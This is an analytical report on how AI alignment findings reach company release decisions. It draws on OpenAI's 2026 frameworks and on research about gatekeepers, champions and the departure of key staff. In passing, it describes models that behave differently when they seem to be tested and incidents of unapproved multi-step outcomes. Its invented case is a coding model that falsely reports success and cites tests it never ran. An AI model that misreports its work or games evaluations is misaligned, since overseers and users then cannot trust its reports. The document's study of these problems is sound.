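# How alignment research findings reach deployment decisions inside companies

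## How a safety finding can change a release

Alignment research is work on whether AI models act as their developers and users intend, and on how to make them do so. The companies that build the models do much of this work themselves, and the results sometimes change what they release. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dropped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on alignment tests.

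Several people and documents usually stand between a test result and a decision like that one. A channel is a path a finding takes from the people who made it to the people who decide. A carrier is the person a channel depends on at a given step.

### What alignment research produces

The finding is most often a test result. An evaluation is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers run on a model to measure some property, such as how often it gives a false account of its own work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed evaluations alongside monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to bring out bad behavior. The company acknowledges that each method has limitations. One known problem with fixed evaluations is that a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, so a good score may not carry over to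 ordinary use.

Other research yields a training method, such as rewarding a model when it admits that it failed. Research can also yield a monitoring tool, which checks what a model does without changing the model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered monitoring tool: activation probes (small classifiers that read the model's internal numerical states), a second model that reviews behavior, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation, and finally human responders.

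A researcher may also warn that, in their judgment, something will go wrong. The warning may include no numbers and may exist only in a memo or in someone's memory of a meeting, which makes it easy to set aside and hard to trace later.

When a company releases a model, it often publishes a system card, a report describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Much of what outsiders know about alignment results comes from these cards.

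### What a company can decide

A release decision is any decision to allow, limit, delay, refuse or reverse the use of a model inside or outside the company. Employees usually get a model first, and they may give it access to internal code and computers long before customers see it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections at each stage.

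After internal use, a company can give access to selected customers or go straight to general release. It can also pause. In July 2026, OpenAI described incidents in which each step a model took could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved, and it paused internal deployment of that model. A pause can affect research too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes significant costs and delays from tighter security around training and testing. A company can also roll back a release by withdrawing a model already in use and perhaps restoring an older one.

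Companies approve many releases only on certain conditions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives an example from September 2026. The company judged that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, and it required stronger safeguards for the release. That finding was about capability, meaning what a model can do, but alignment findings, which are about what a model tends to do, can also lead to conditions.

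### One finding, step by step

Suppose that a company is about to release a new coding model. A researcher gives the model 500 programming tasks that it cannot complete and counts how often it falsely claims success in its closing message. It does so 30 times (6%), compared with 10 times (2%) for the previous model. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one in a thousand comparisons.

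At this point she can drop the finding without anyone noticing. She may decide that impossible tasks are an unfair test, or she may have a more urgent project.

If she goes on, a colleague tries to replicate the result. Computing time is short, so he runs only 100 new tasks on each model and gets 4 false messages from one and 2 from the other. Those numbers are consistent with a true gap of four percentage points, but also with no gap. He could still write in good faith that "the effect did not replicate", and that would probably end the matter. The training team can do the same damage by accident if it has meanwhile produced a newer version of the model, because anyone can then object that the result describes a version the company will never ship.

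The finding then goes into a written report, where wording and placement matter a great deal. "Three times as many false reports as the last model" and "no false report in 94% of cases" describe the same data. An editor can put the figure in the first paragraph or include it only in an average over twenty tests, on most of which the new model did better.

Some companies set the format of such reports in advance. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for the most severe risks, staff compile a Capabilities Report with test results and any observations that should affect how readers interpret them. A separate Safeguards Report covers the planned protections, their effectiveness, and the remaining risk. A stricter form is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration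 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) and acknowledged how hard it would be to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

A group of advisers then makes a recommendation based on the report. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group does this for risks under the framework. It can recommend deployment, ask for further tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. The rules push the group somewhat toward mild recommendations, since it is supposed to strive for ones that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. In the invented case, the advisers recommend release on condition that a person approves every change the model makes to live software.

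They could also decide that the finding is outside their responsibility. OpenAI's framework deals with severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A 6% rate of false success messages falls far below that. The rate is relevant mainly as evidence against a safeguard. If a model has dangerous capabilities, the company may want to argue that it shows very few signs of deception, and the researcher's figure would count against that argument. For a less capable model, the figure would have to influence the decision in some other way.

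An executive then makes the decision, weighing the launch date, a competitor's product and waiting customers. She can accept the condition, overrule it, or weaken it from "a person must approve" to "we advise users to approve."

After a company accepts the recommendation, engineers still have to build the approval step, and a product manager may let customers switch it off. Six months later, someone who doesn't know why the step was added may remove it because customers complain about the delay, and the researcher may never hear about it.

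After the first result, a finding must pass through five steps: replication, report, recommendation, decision and carrying out the condition. If it has a 90% chance of getting through each step intact, its chance of getting through all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A second channel with the same odds would raise the chance that at least one succeeds to about 83%, provided the two channels fail independently. If the same researcher runs the tests, drafts the report and is someone the executive listens to, her resignation closes both channels. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several channels that people thought were independent. In studies of other research organizations, people in such positions are called, among other things, gatekeepers, whom colleagues consult for outside knowledge, and champions, who push an idea at some personal risk.

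### Release review and method adoption

The invented finding went through release review, in which a company weighs a finding when it decides whether and how to release a model. The researcher could instead have taken it to the training team. Suppose that team rewards honest reports of failure and brings the false messages down to 1% before any adviser meets. This route is method adoption, in which a finding changes how a company trains, tests or monitors its models, whether or not a release is in question. The research has then had a large effect, but the record of the release decision may not include it.

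After the July incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model, built new evaluations based on the incidents, and rebuilt its safety system to monitor whole sequences of actions.

A carrier's task depends on the route. In release review, someone must say yes or no by a deadline, and the carrier has to make a result credible to people who did not run the test. A method may be adopted without a formal decision. An engineer tries it and keeps it if it works, or drops it if it slows everything down. An engineer may need approval, though, if the method has high computing overhead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and few engineers could commit a company to that on their own. A carrier's departure probably also does less harm when the method is already in the ordinary training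 code and others can run it than when the finding is a warning that one person repeats at meetings.

### Advising and deciding

OpenAI's 2025 framework clearly separates advisory authority, the power to recommend a decision, from deciding authority, the power to make it. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes all final decisions and can accept whatever risk remains. It can also decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which has no power to "filibuster." Leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. A committee of the board can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

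The advisers decide whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, and they can call for deeper tests. Both powers affect what evidence will exist, and they can matter as much as a final vote. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so even a committee's decision may depend on one person.

In May, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin reported that by August the company was rewriting it, so the 2025 text is best read as an example of how a company can divide these powers.

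Formal authority over releases can differ from actual influence. For example, an adviser whose advice the chief executive always follows affects releases more than a committee that never dares to use its veto.

### What would count as influence

A finding influenced a decision if the company would have decided differently without it, for example by releasing the model earlier, to more users or with fewer safeguards. Executives can read a finding, or the system card can include it, without it affecting the decision. If the company in the invented case had already planned human approval to satisfy a large customer, the researcher's result did not change the release, though the documents might look the same as if it had.

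The test needs care when several reasons coincide, as they usually do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names two developments behind the company's concern in August 2026: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. If either one alone would have been enough to slow development, the slowdown would still have happened without the other. Applied naively, the test would then wrongly imply that neither mattered. A better question in such cases is whether the finding would have been enough on its own. The order of events can also help, if the company changed course after one development and before the other.

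Commercial motives complicate this further. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) expected skeptics to call the cancellation a bid for investors' attention, but countered that investors seemed to be reacting badly to safety worries. Such evidence makes the motive less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Companies also choose most of what outsiders see. OpenAI's framework promises to publish test results and the reasons for deployment decisions, but the company may redact or summarize them. The promise also covers only major deployments, so it doesn't apply to a model that is never released. OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only after a newspaper reported it, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

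This disclosure bias could make alignment research look either more or less influential than it is. Companies have reason to publicize the times they listened to a finding, while findings that executives overruled tend to stay private. But findings that ended a project early, before it had a public name, also tend to stay private. Nobody outside the companies knows which kind of unpublicized finding is more common.

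### What each kind of evidence can show

No single source avoids these problems. Field studies of research organizations can show who consults whom and where ideas get stuck, in more detail than any AI company has let outsiders see, but AI companies may not work the same way. Studies of what happens when a key person dies or leaves come closer to an experiment, because the loss may have little to do with the quality of the work. But these studies measure outcomes such as a fall in published papers, which is very different from a changed release decision.

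Lawsuits and official inquiries have forced drug and aerospace firms to release internal memos, so a reader can sometimes trace a warning through the company, which is rarely possible elsewhere. But inquiries mostly follow disasters, so warnings that people heeded in time are less well documented.

At AI companies, written rules establish who is supposed to decide, but those rules may go unused. Companies announce release decisions with dates and reasons that they select themselves. Published training methods are easier to check, at least when a company names the method it used in a particular model, though this seldom reveals who argued for the method or what it displaced. Only insiders can say what the decision would have been the day before the finding arrived. They speak from memory, often under confidentiality agreements, and may have attended only some of the relevant meetings.

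## Field studies of research moving between teams

Companies had trouble getting results out of their laboratories long before they built AI models, a problem engineers call technology transfer. Pugh's *Technology Transfer* uses the term for the passage of technical knowledge or devices from research to development, then to manufacturing, and on to sales and services. Pugh noted that technology sometimes also flows backward, in a less orderly way. Since the 1960s, management researchers have studied this transfer mainly by asking laboratory staff whom they talk to and comparing the answers with how well their projects went.

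### Who asks whom

Thomas Allen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the best-known field studies between 1963 and 1973 and collected them in *Managing the Flow of Technology* (1977). He began with teams working in parallel on the same government-funded problems, so he could see how each team's way of gathering information related to the quality of its work. The more successful teams talked more with colleagues in their own company, and with a wider range of them.

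Allen then traced how outside knowledge got into a laboratory. Most engineers had little direct contact with outside sources, so they got this knowledge by asking a few colleagues who read widely and knew people elsewhere. Allen called these colleagues technological gatekeepers, a misleading name because they let knowledge in rather than keeping it out.

Other studies found the same pattern. Allen and Cohen reported in 1969 that, in two laboratories, the people who supplied colleagues with information either had more outside contacts or read more of the literature than other staff. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare cover ten laboratories. In nine of them, the most frequent communicators read clearly more refereed journals than their colleagues, and in all seven with data on outside contacts, they had more regular ones. Taylor (1977), in *A longitudinal analysis of technical communication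 in research and development*, followed 184 engineers for five years and also found that information entered through gatekeepers.

Gatekeepers were usually among the best engineers in the organization. Most were first-level supervisors or ranked lower, and Allen seldom found them in senior management. Everyone knew who the gatekeepers were, but management could not create new ones by appointing them. In *How Internet technologies impact information flows in R&D*, Whelan, Teigland and colleagues blame the failure of formal appointments mainly on the appointees' lack of networking skills. They also note that gatekeepers had seldom been in the organization for less than five years. An AI company that appoints a "safety liaison" may therefore wait a long time before that person can pass research between teams effectively.

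In Allen's work on gatekeepers between countries, the gatekeepers tended to be engineers or scientists who had worked abroad and come home. Visiting foreigners had plenty of contacts abroad but too few in the host country. If the same is true between teams, a product engineer who spends a year with the alignment researchers and then returns would probably bring more research to the product team than a researcher on loan to it.

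Allen also found that scientists pass on results mostly in writing, while engineers rely on personal contact. Engineers used the literature mainly at the start of a project, and much less from about a third of the way through. They consulted colleagues heavily at the start and again about two-thirds of the way through. A written alignment report that arrives shortly before launch would therefore reach engineers when they read least, though a colleague who raised the findings somewhat earlier might still get their attention.

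The chance that two people discussed technical work at least once a week fell steeply with distance over the first few tens of meters and then leveled off at a low value. Allen so wanted managers to think about stairs, elevators and office layouts, and he returned to the subject in *Architecture and communication among product development engineers* (1997). Some of the drop may occur because companies seat people together when their work requires them to talk. Chat and video calls have presumably weakened the effect, though they do less for chance conversations than for helping people reach someone they already think of asking.

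### When a go-between helps

Allen's studies did not show whether projects with gatekeepers did better. *External Communication and Project Performance* (Katz and Tushman, 1979; published in a journal as Tushman and Katz, 1980) tested this at the research and development (R&D) facility of a large American corporation. The facility's 345 professionals each belonged to one of 61 projects. On one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, they listed everyone they had talked to about work that day. The response rate was 93%, and 68% of the conversations inside the laboratory were reported by both parties.

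Katz and Tushman defined a gatekeeper as anyone in the top fifth both for conversations within the department and for conversations outside the company. Nine managers used a seven-point scale to rate the projects they knew. Projects with gatekeepers averaged 4.70 and those without averaged 4.53, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Separating the projects by type of work gave very different results. In this table, a correlation of 1 would mean that gatekeepers and high ratings always went together, and −1 would mean the reverse.

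| Type of project | Projects with a gatekeeper | Projects without | Correlation between having a gatekeeper and rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 5 | 9 | −0.47 |
| Development of new products | 8 | 15 | 0.51 |
| Technical service on existing products | 7 | 16 | no significant difference |

They attributed the difference to language. A development team builds up its own vocabulary, standards and sense of what matters, so outside information has to be translated before the team can use it. Members of a project on the physics of glass share a language with glass physicists everywhere, so they can talk to them directly, and a go-between only hinders them.

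The conversation records fit this account. In development projects without a gatekeeper, talking more with outsiders correlated with lower ratings (−0.45). In those with a gatekeeper, it correlated with higher ratings, even after Katz and Tushman left out the gatekeeper's own conversations (0.55). They inferred that gatekeepers also teach colleagues how to use outside contacts. In development and technical service, projects had lower ratings the more their supervisors talked to outsiders, when those supervisors were not gatekeepers themselves.

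The −0.47 correlation comes from only 14 research projects. Its 95% range is roughly −0.80 to 0.08, so gatekeepers may have made no difference in those projects. The range for development projects, about 0.12 to 0.76, excludes zero. A struggling team may also look outside for help, which would produce a negative correlation between outside communication and ratings without any translation problem. Katz and Tushman found no significant differences in age, education or time on the project between the groups, but this doesn't show whether struggling teams sought more outside help.

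The study also concerns links to the world outside the company, whereas an alignment finding usually has to move inside it. The argument about language still seems relevant. Alignment researchers can talk to academics in their field without help, but they would need a translator to talk to the product team, whose members use different terms and measure success differently.

### Why so few people span a boundary

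A boundary spanner passes information between groups that do not share a language, a workplace or goals. Michael Tushman and Thomas Scanlan argued in 1981 that this requires someone who understands how both sides describe and classify their work and who has strong connections to both. Katz and Tushman point to earlier evidence that people with many outside contacts but weak internal ones are often isolated and often perform poorly. A safety researcher who is well known at conferences but whom nobody on the product side consults would be in that position.

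Tushman and Scanlan (1981), in *Characteristics and External Orientations of Boundary Spanning Individuals*, found that the characteristics of boundary spanners also varied with the type of work and the boundary they spanned. Someone who is good at following university research may be bad at dealing with the sales department. But they also found substantial overlap between roles, with the same people often covering several boundaries.

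In *The Influence of Boundary Spanning Supervision on the Turnover and Promotion*, a study of engineers, Katz and Tushman (1982) distinguished gatekeepers, who link a project to sources outside the company, from internal liaisons, who link it to other parts of the company. Liaisons are closer to the role needed to carry an alignment finding between teams. Of 61 project supervisors, 11 were only liaisons, eight were only gatekeepers, seven were both and 35 were neither. Losing one of the seven who filled both roles would cut two links at once, a common-cause failure.

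Within five years, 11 of the 15 gatekeeping supervisors had moved into management and three had left the company. Allen rarely found gatekeepers in higher management, so a promotion may weaken a channel, as a departure can, although it could also give the former gatekeeper more say in decisions.

Gatekeepers, who communicate heavily both inside and outside their group, are scarce partly because they have to meet two cutoffs. If the two habits were unrelated, only 4% of people would be in the top fifth for both. Whelan and colleagues used nearly the same cutoffs in 2008 in a 76-person R&D group at a medical device company. They classified four people as gatekeepers, ten as heavy communicators inside the group only, ten as heavy users of outside sources only, and 46 as none of these. Chance alone would have put about three of those 70 people in both top fifths. Counts of gatekeepers are therefore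 weak evidence that skill at translation is rare, even if translation is hard.

Whelan and colleagues concluded from this survey and 11 interviews that a group still needs gatekeeping but no longer needs one person to do all of it. With the internet, one employee can find outside information and another can spread it. They cite a 2003 study by Harada of a Japanese company, where the people with the best outside connections were mostly different from those with the best internal ones.

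An AI company could split the work the same way, with a researcher who understands the result and a colleague the product team trusts. Each would be easier to replace than someone who did both. But the split adds a handoff, and in the earlier illustration, this sixth step would lower a finding's chance of getting through from 59% to 53%.

### Getting research into products

Conversation counts measure contact between teams, but not whether a product team uses a research result. Cohen, Keller and Streeter studied use more directly in 1979 by examining 18 IBM projects, some of which had moved from research into commercial products while others had failed. The textbook *Managing Research, Development, and Innovation* lists the factors from their study in order of importance, starting with technical understanding, which means that research staff need to understand the main technology fully.

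Including failures makes this more informative than a collection of success stories, but once a project has failed, it is easy to decide in hindsight that the researchers never really understood it. Even so, the factor poses a problem for alignment research. In the invented case, a researcher can count false success messages quite accurately without any idea why the model writes them.

IBM later tried to give product divisions a stake in research from the start. InformIT reports that under IBM's Joint Programs, each division sets aside part of its budget for joint work, and IBM Research matches every dollar. Product staff work alongside the researchers and sometimes direct projects. MIT Technology Review's *Old Dogs Can Learn New Tricks* (2001) describes IBM research managers as knowledge brokers who also got to know an assigned business unit. It adds that the business units paid for a growing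 share of research.

The arrangement gives the receiving team a reason to want the result. It would probably work for some alignment research. Customers dislike a coding model that falsely reports success, so a product team might gladly pay half the cost of fixing that. The same team has much less reason to fund a test that could delay its launch. If product budgets paid for most alignment research, the tests most likely to produce unwelcome results might be the first to lose funding.

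### Why good practices don't spread

Managers often blame failed transfers on people's unwillingness to share or learn. In 1996, Gabriel Szulanski tested that explanation using 271 observations of 122 attempts to transfer best practices within eight companies. He called the difficulty of such transfers "stickiness" and analyzed it with canonical correlation, a statistical method that identifies the combination of possible causes most closely correlated with a combination of difficulties.

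Szulanski found that knowledge-related barriers hindered the transfer of practices between groups more than lack of motivation did. Recipients often lacked absorptive capacity, the background needed to recognize and use new knowledge. Another barrier was causal ambiguity, which meant that nobody could say exactly why a practice worked. Sometimes the two groups also had a difficult relationship.

All of these problems could affect an alignment method. Suppose a research team finds a reward scheme that makes a small model more honest. A training team without specialists in such schemes may not be able to tell whether an odd result is a bug. If nobody knows which part of the scheme improves honesty, the training team cannot safely simplify it for a larger model.

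People can also abandon a practice after adopting it. Knowledge at Wharton explains that in one of Szulanski's stages the new practice gradually becomes routine, and difficulties at that point can lead people to go back to the old way. An example would be someone removing an approval step six months after a launch.

His finding about motivation is harder to apply here. The practices in his sample already worked better somewhere in the company. Hardly anyone objects in principle to a better way of doing their job, so motivation could make less difference. A finding that a product isn't ready sets the recipients back even if they understand it perfectly, so unwillingness may well be the main barrier in that case.

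### Words, meanings and interests

Paul Carlile, who observed departments developing products together, distinguished three kinds of boundary between groups in *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (2004). At a syntactic boundary, people lack shared words. At a semantic boundary, they share words but interpret them differently. At a pragmatic boundary, they understand each other, but acting on the knowledge would leave at least one of them worse off.

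The invented coding model can illustrate all three. Three weeks before launch, the researcher tells the product team that the model scores 6% for "false success", up from 2% for the previous model. The product team's dashboard already has a "false success rate", the share of sessions that a customer reopens within a day. That rate is 1%, so the product manager thinks the researcher has made a mistake. They are using the same term for different measures, and they can clear this up in one meeting by writing down that her figure covers only tasks the model could not complete.

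They now agree on the definition but still disagree about whether 6% is bad. The manager estimates that 2% of customers' requests are impossible. At 100,000 requests a day, that means 2,000 impossible requests and about 120 false messages. That is about one false message in every 830 requests, which looks to the manager like a minor quality problem. The researcher cares more about the tripling. To her it suggests that training has taught the model to claim success when it can't deliver, and that its reports may be least reliable where nobody can check them.

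Sending the score again would not help here. The researcher and the manager could read fifty of the false messages together, or run the test on real customer tasks. Suppose they find several messages reporting tests that were never run. The manager now sees why this is more than a quality problem, and the researcher learns that most customers run their own tests and would catch the error.

Retraining would take four weeks, but the sales team has promised the model to a large customer in three. Either the manager has to break that promise or the researcher has to accept a model she considers unreliable. Both now understand the score, so a better explanation won't settle the disagreement.

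Carlile thought people at this boundary have to change what they know and do, often using something both sides can inspect and alter, such as a drawing or a prototype. Here it could be a short list of options and their drawbacks: launch on time with human approval of every change, launch only to customers who run their own tests, or retrain and launch a week late. Someone with authority over both teams may still have to choose.

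The example also shows how people can misdiagnose a dispute. A researcher who treats a conflict of interests as a misunderstanding will keep improving her charts. This may suit a manager, who can keep asking for clarification until launch day. The reverse also happens, when a researcher mistakes honest confusion about a number for bad faith and stops explaining it.

### Champions

Unlike gatekeepers, who mostly answer questions, champions push ideas on people who have not asked for them. Donald Schön introduced the role in *Champions for Radical New Inventions* (1963), arguing that organizations resist radical new ideas too strongly for ordinary procedures to work, so such an idea dies unless a champion takes it up.

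Schön's claim is difficult to test because people remember who fought for a successful invention but may forget who championed an idea that died early. In *Champions of Technological Innovation* (1990), Jane Howell and Christopher Higgins compared matched champions and non-champions more systematically. The champions took more risks, tried to influence others more often, used a greater variety of tactics, and relied more on inspiring people with a vision. The study doesn't show how much a champion improves an idea's chances, because it compared people rather than ideas with and without a champion.

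Schön's argument probably applies more strongly to unwelcome safety findings than to the inventions he had in mind. An inventor can promise sales, but someone who argues for delay mostly promises that something bad won't happen. If the company does delay, nobody may ever find out whether she was right.

A safety champion also has to protect her credibility. Suppose one release in ten has a serious problem, and she warns about all of those but also about 80% of the harmless releases. When she warns about a release, the chance that it has a serious problem is only 12%, barely above the 10% an executive would assume without her warning. If she warned about only 10% of the harmless releases, the chance would be 53%. An executive who ignores her frequent warnings isn't necessarily careless, but may also ignore her when a release does have a serious problem.

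### How far this carries to AI companies

Most of these studies are old, and most are correlational. Nobody assigned gatekeepers to projects at random. Katz and Tushman's project data come from a single facility, and even the 2008 survey was done before OpenAI existed. But people still misunderstand each other's measurements, so knowing both teams probably still helps.

The larger problem is how the studies measured success. The managers who rated projects for Katz and Tushman considered schedule, budget and cost, along with innovativeness and cooperation. Someone who brought in a finding that delayed a product by two months could have lowered the project's rating, even if the delay was justified. By that measure, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled, might count as a failed project, although the alignment results evidently reached the people who made the decision.

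Gatekeeping also depends on people wanting the information. The engineers Allen studied went to gatekeepers because they had technical problems to solve. An executive with a launch date can avoid a colleague who is likely to bring bad news, and a gatekeeper cannot make the executive ask.

For these reasons, the laboratory studies are probably a better guide to method adoption than to release review. A training team often wants what an alignment method offers, such as a model that follows instructions more reliably, in which case the main obstacles are likely to be the ones Szulanski found. Release review has the same problems of words and meaning, but when a finding implies delay, a good translator can only help the two sides understand what they disagree about. The outcome then depends more on who has the authority to decide and whether the rules require that person to hear the finding.

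## What is measured when a key person leaves or is added

Katz and Tushman could not rule out that good projects attract well-connected people. Economists have used sudden deaths, which largely avoid this problem, to measure how much colleagues depended on the person who died. Software researchers have counted how many projects survive losing their main developers. A Canadian team instead added a go-between to randomly chosen health departments.

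### Deaths of star scientists

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008; journal version 2010) starts with 10,349 elite American life scientists, 112 of whom died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. The economists followed 5,267 medical school coauthors of those 112 and paired nearly all of them with similar researchers whose star coauthor had not died.

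After the star's death, the coauthors' output fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group, with each paper weighted by how often other researchers cite its journal. Excluding papers they wrote with the star, their output still fell by about 5%. The decline took three or four years to become statistically significant, so someone who checked after six months might have concluded that the death made no difference. Output showed no sign of recovering.

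Azoulay and colleagues think the coauthors mainly lost a source of ideas. The quarter of coauthors whose research topics overlapped most with the star's had a larger decline, an estimated 12.2%. Working at the same institution as the star made no detectable difference.

The study also tested a role closer to that of a carrier, the broker, who links many researchers who otherwise have few connections to each other. Coauthors of stars who were brokers lost only slightly more than coauthors of other stars. The difference wasn't significant, but its 95% range runs from an extra loss of about 11% to a gain of about 6%, so the study leaves open whether brokers matter.

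The decline also doesn't show that science as a whole lost anything. Azoulay and colleagues point out that another group of researchers may expand when a star's group shrinks.

### Deaths of inventors

Most people who pass on findings inside companies are not stars. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-specific capital and innovation*, used American tax and patent records to study inventors with more ordinary careers. They matched each of 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger to a living inventor with the same birth year and number of patent applications. They then compared 14,150 surviving co-inventors of those who had died with 13,350 co-inventors of the living matches.

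The two groups' earnings and patents followed similar paths before the deaths. Eight years afterward, inventors who had lost a co-inventor earned about 4% less, or $7,000 a year, and had 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations.

Other inventors at the same employer had no such losses, at least in firms with fewer than 2,000 employees, and produced slightly more patents. Jaravel and colleagues also found no detectable effect on the co-inventors' other co-inventors. Survivors who had worked most closely with the deceased had the largest losses. For every additional 10 percentage points of a survivor's patents that involved the deceased, the annual loss of earnings grew by about $750. Survivors' total patents fell by 9%, but the patents they produced without the deceased fell by only about 3%, so most of the loss was joint work that no longer happened.

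Jaravel and colleagues say these inventors lost "team-specific capital", meaning skills and knowledge useful only with a particular partner. Their tests suggest that it builds up over shared projects rather than coming from a lucky initial match. Azoulay and colleagues found no significant link between the closeness of a collaboration and the size of the loss, perhaps because stars also influence people who rarely work with them.

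A researcher who has brought results to the same product manager for five years probably knows when her doubts are serious, and she probably knows which objections he has already checked. His successor can inherit the test code but not this understanding. After he leaves, the company's research output could look normal even though the manager hears about fewer problems.

Losing someone to resignation could do less or more damage than losing them to death. Someone who resigns from an AI company, as some safety researchers have, may still answer a former colleague's questions, though confidentiality agreements limit what either can discuss. People may also resign because nobody listened to them, in which case the channel from research to decisions had failed before they left.

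### Software with one main developer

The truck factor of a software project is the smallest number of developers whose departure would put it in serious trouble. The name comes from imagining that a truck hits them. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) estimated it for 1,932 popular GitHub projects in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*. They identified who had written most of each file, then looked for the smallest group of developers who were the main authors of at least half the files.

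Of the projects, 57% had one key developer and another 25% had two. In total, 315 projects (16%) lost all their key developers, and 128 of these (41%) recovered. A single person took over in 86% of the recoveries. In about half of the recoveries, everyone who took over had contributed to the project before. Most recoveries came within a year.

Someone who writes most of the code may still be replaceable. Avelino and coauthors asked developers to check the method in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), and developers from 24 projects (39%) agreed that losing the people it identified would cause trouble. Developers from another 21 projects said someone else could take over. The 2019 study counted developers as having left after a year without activity, although about 18% of key developers had at some point stopped for longer than that and come back.

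Recovery looks less likely for ordinary projects. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects, many of them far less popular. About 90% had lost all their key developers at least once, and only 27% of those recovered, nearly always through one person. Different counting rules probably explain part of the gap between 16% and 90%. Avelino and colleagues counted a developer as gone only if someone else was still changing the code a year later, so they would have missed projects where all work stopped at once.

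A survey by Avelino and colleagues of people who rescued projects gives some idea of what a successor needs. Of the 33 who answered, 17 had stepped in because they used the software themselves. Five had trouble getting permission to change the main copy of the code, sometimes because the people who could grant it had disappeared.

Avelino and colleagues warn against applying their figures to closed-source software. A company can pay someone to take over, which volunteers cannot do. But no outsider can rescue a company's internal test, and the company has to notice that it needs a replacement. If a researcher's informal talks with a product manager were never part of her job description, the company may fill her position without anyone continuing those talks.

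### Programs whose champion left

Health-care studies track the introduction of a new practice, which is closer to a champion's work. *Enablers and Inhibitors to Implementing Tobacco Cessation Interventions within Homeless-Serving Agencies* describes three agencies that had begun helping homeless clients quit smoking. At one, the champion left and the program stalled for several months until the agency found a new champion. At another, the person who had brought in the program left soon after it began, then the other manager in charge left too, and the program ended. The third agency withdrew because it had taken on too much other work.

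*Implementation of the BETTER 2 program*, a study of disease prevention in primary care, describes a clinic where the program lost its advocate when a physician left, and recruitment stalled. The practitioner who delivered the program also couldn't work for a time, because she needed a collaborating physician to practice. A company might have the same problems if it lost its most persuasive safety researcher and that person was also the only one with authority to approve a test.

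A departure did less harm in a case from *Champions as catalysts for change*. The replacement knew less than the champion who had left, but several other champions were ready to help, and the change continued after a delay.

These accounts come mainly from interviews, and people may blame a departure for a failure that had already begun. A champion may also leave because the program is failing. This is less of a concern in *Multi-tiered external facilitation*, because outside support ended when the trial's active phase did. Without monthly calls and reminders from a nurse, many local teams stopped meeting regularly, though the loss affected some sites less than others.

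Researchers also give failed programs little attention. The review *Built to last?* found that only eight of 124 studies explicitly reported on programs that had ended. In one of the eight, 18 of 49 community mental health sites had dropped a project, partly for lack of money. Champions' departures are one of several causes of failure, and these studies cannot show what share of failures they cause.

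### A trial of adding a go-between

If losing a carrier does harm, appointing one might help. *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation and exchange* (Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues, 2009) tested something similar in Canadian public health. The researchers randomly assigned 108 of the country's 141 public health departments to three groups of 36. Every department could use an online registry of research reviews. The second group also received seven weekly emails, each linking to a review about children's body weight and a short summary. The third group received the emails and a knowledge broker, who helped staff find research and apply it to local plans. The broker contacted them at least monthly and offered a site visit and workshops.

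The main outcome was how far staff thought research had entered into a recent decision, on a scale from one to seven. The groups did not differ significantly. The other outcome was how many of 11 practices with good evidence behind them each department was using. These are the estimated averages:

| Group | Practices before | Practices after |
|---|---|---|
| Registry only | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Registry and emails | 5.5 | 6.9 |
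| Registry, emails and broker | 6.5 | 6.1 |

The change in the number of practices was 1.67 higher in the email group than in the registry group (95% range 0.37 to 2.97) and 0.19 lower in the broker group (95% range −1.50 to 1.12). The email group started about one practice behind, so part of its gain may have been catching up. The broker group's departments received the same emails but showed no gain over the registry group, and a different starting point doesn't explain this because the two groups started level.

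Dobbins and colleagues suggest that the broker may have slowed staff decisions during the study year by teaching staff how to find and judge research. Each department also got only about seven working days of help a year, because one full-time broker served 30 departments. Around 15% of departments did not engage with the broker at all, and another 15% engaged only to a limited extent. In many departments, only one decision-maker worked with the broker. Turnover was also high. Across the whole trial, a different person answered the final survey in 30% of departments, so some of what the broker taught may have been lost when the original respondent left.

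The results also varied with how much a department valued research. Where staff rated the value of research low, the broker group improved most. Where they rated it high, the email group improved most and the broker group may have lost ground. This pattern is less certain than the main result, because the team looked at several characteristics of the departments. A plausible explanation is that people who already want research need only the right summary at the right time, while others need someone to help them see why it matters.

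The trial gives AI companies reason to doubt that appointing a liaison will be enough. Sending a short message about a release to the person who decides on it takes little effort and may do more. If a company appoints a liaison, it could give her a few teams rather than thirty, start with the teams that use alignment results least, and make sure she knows several people in each. It should also check whether decisions change, since the Canadian broker would have looked successful if judged by the number of meetings.

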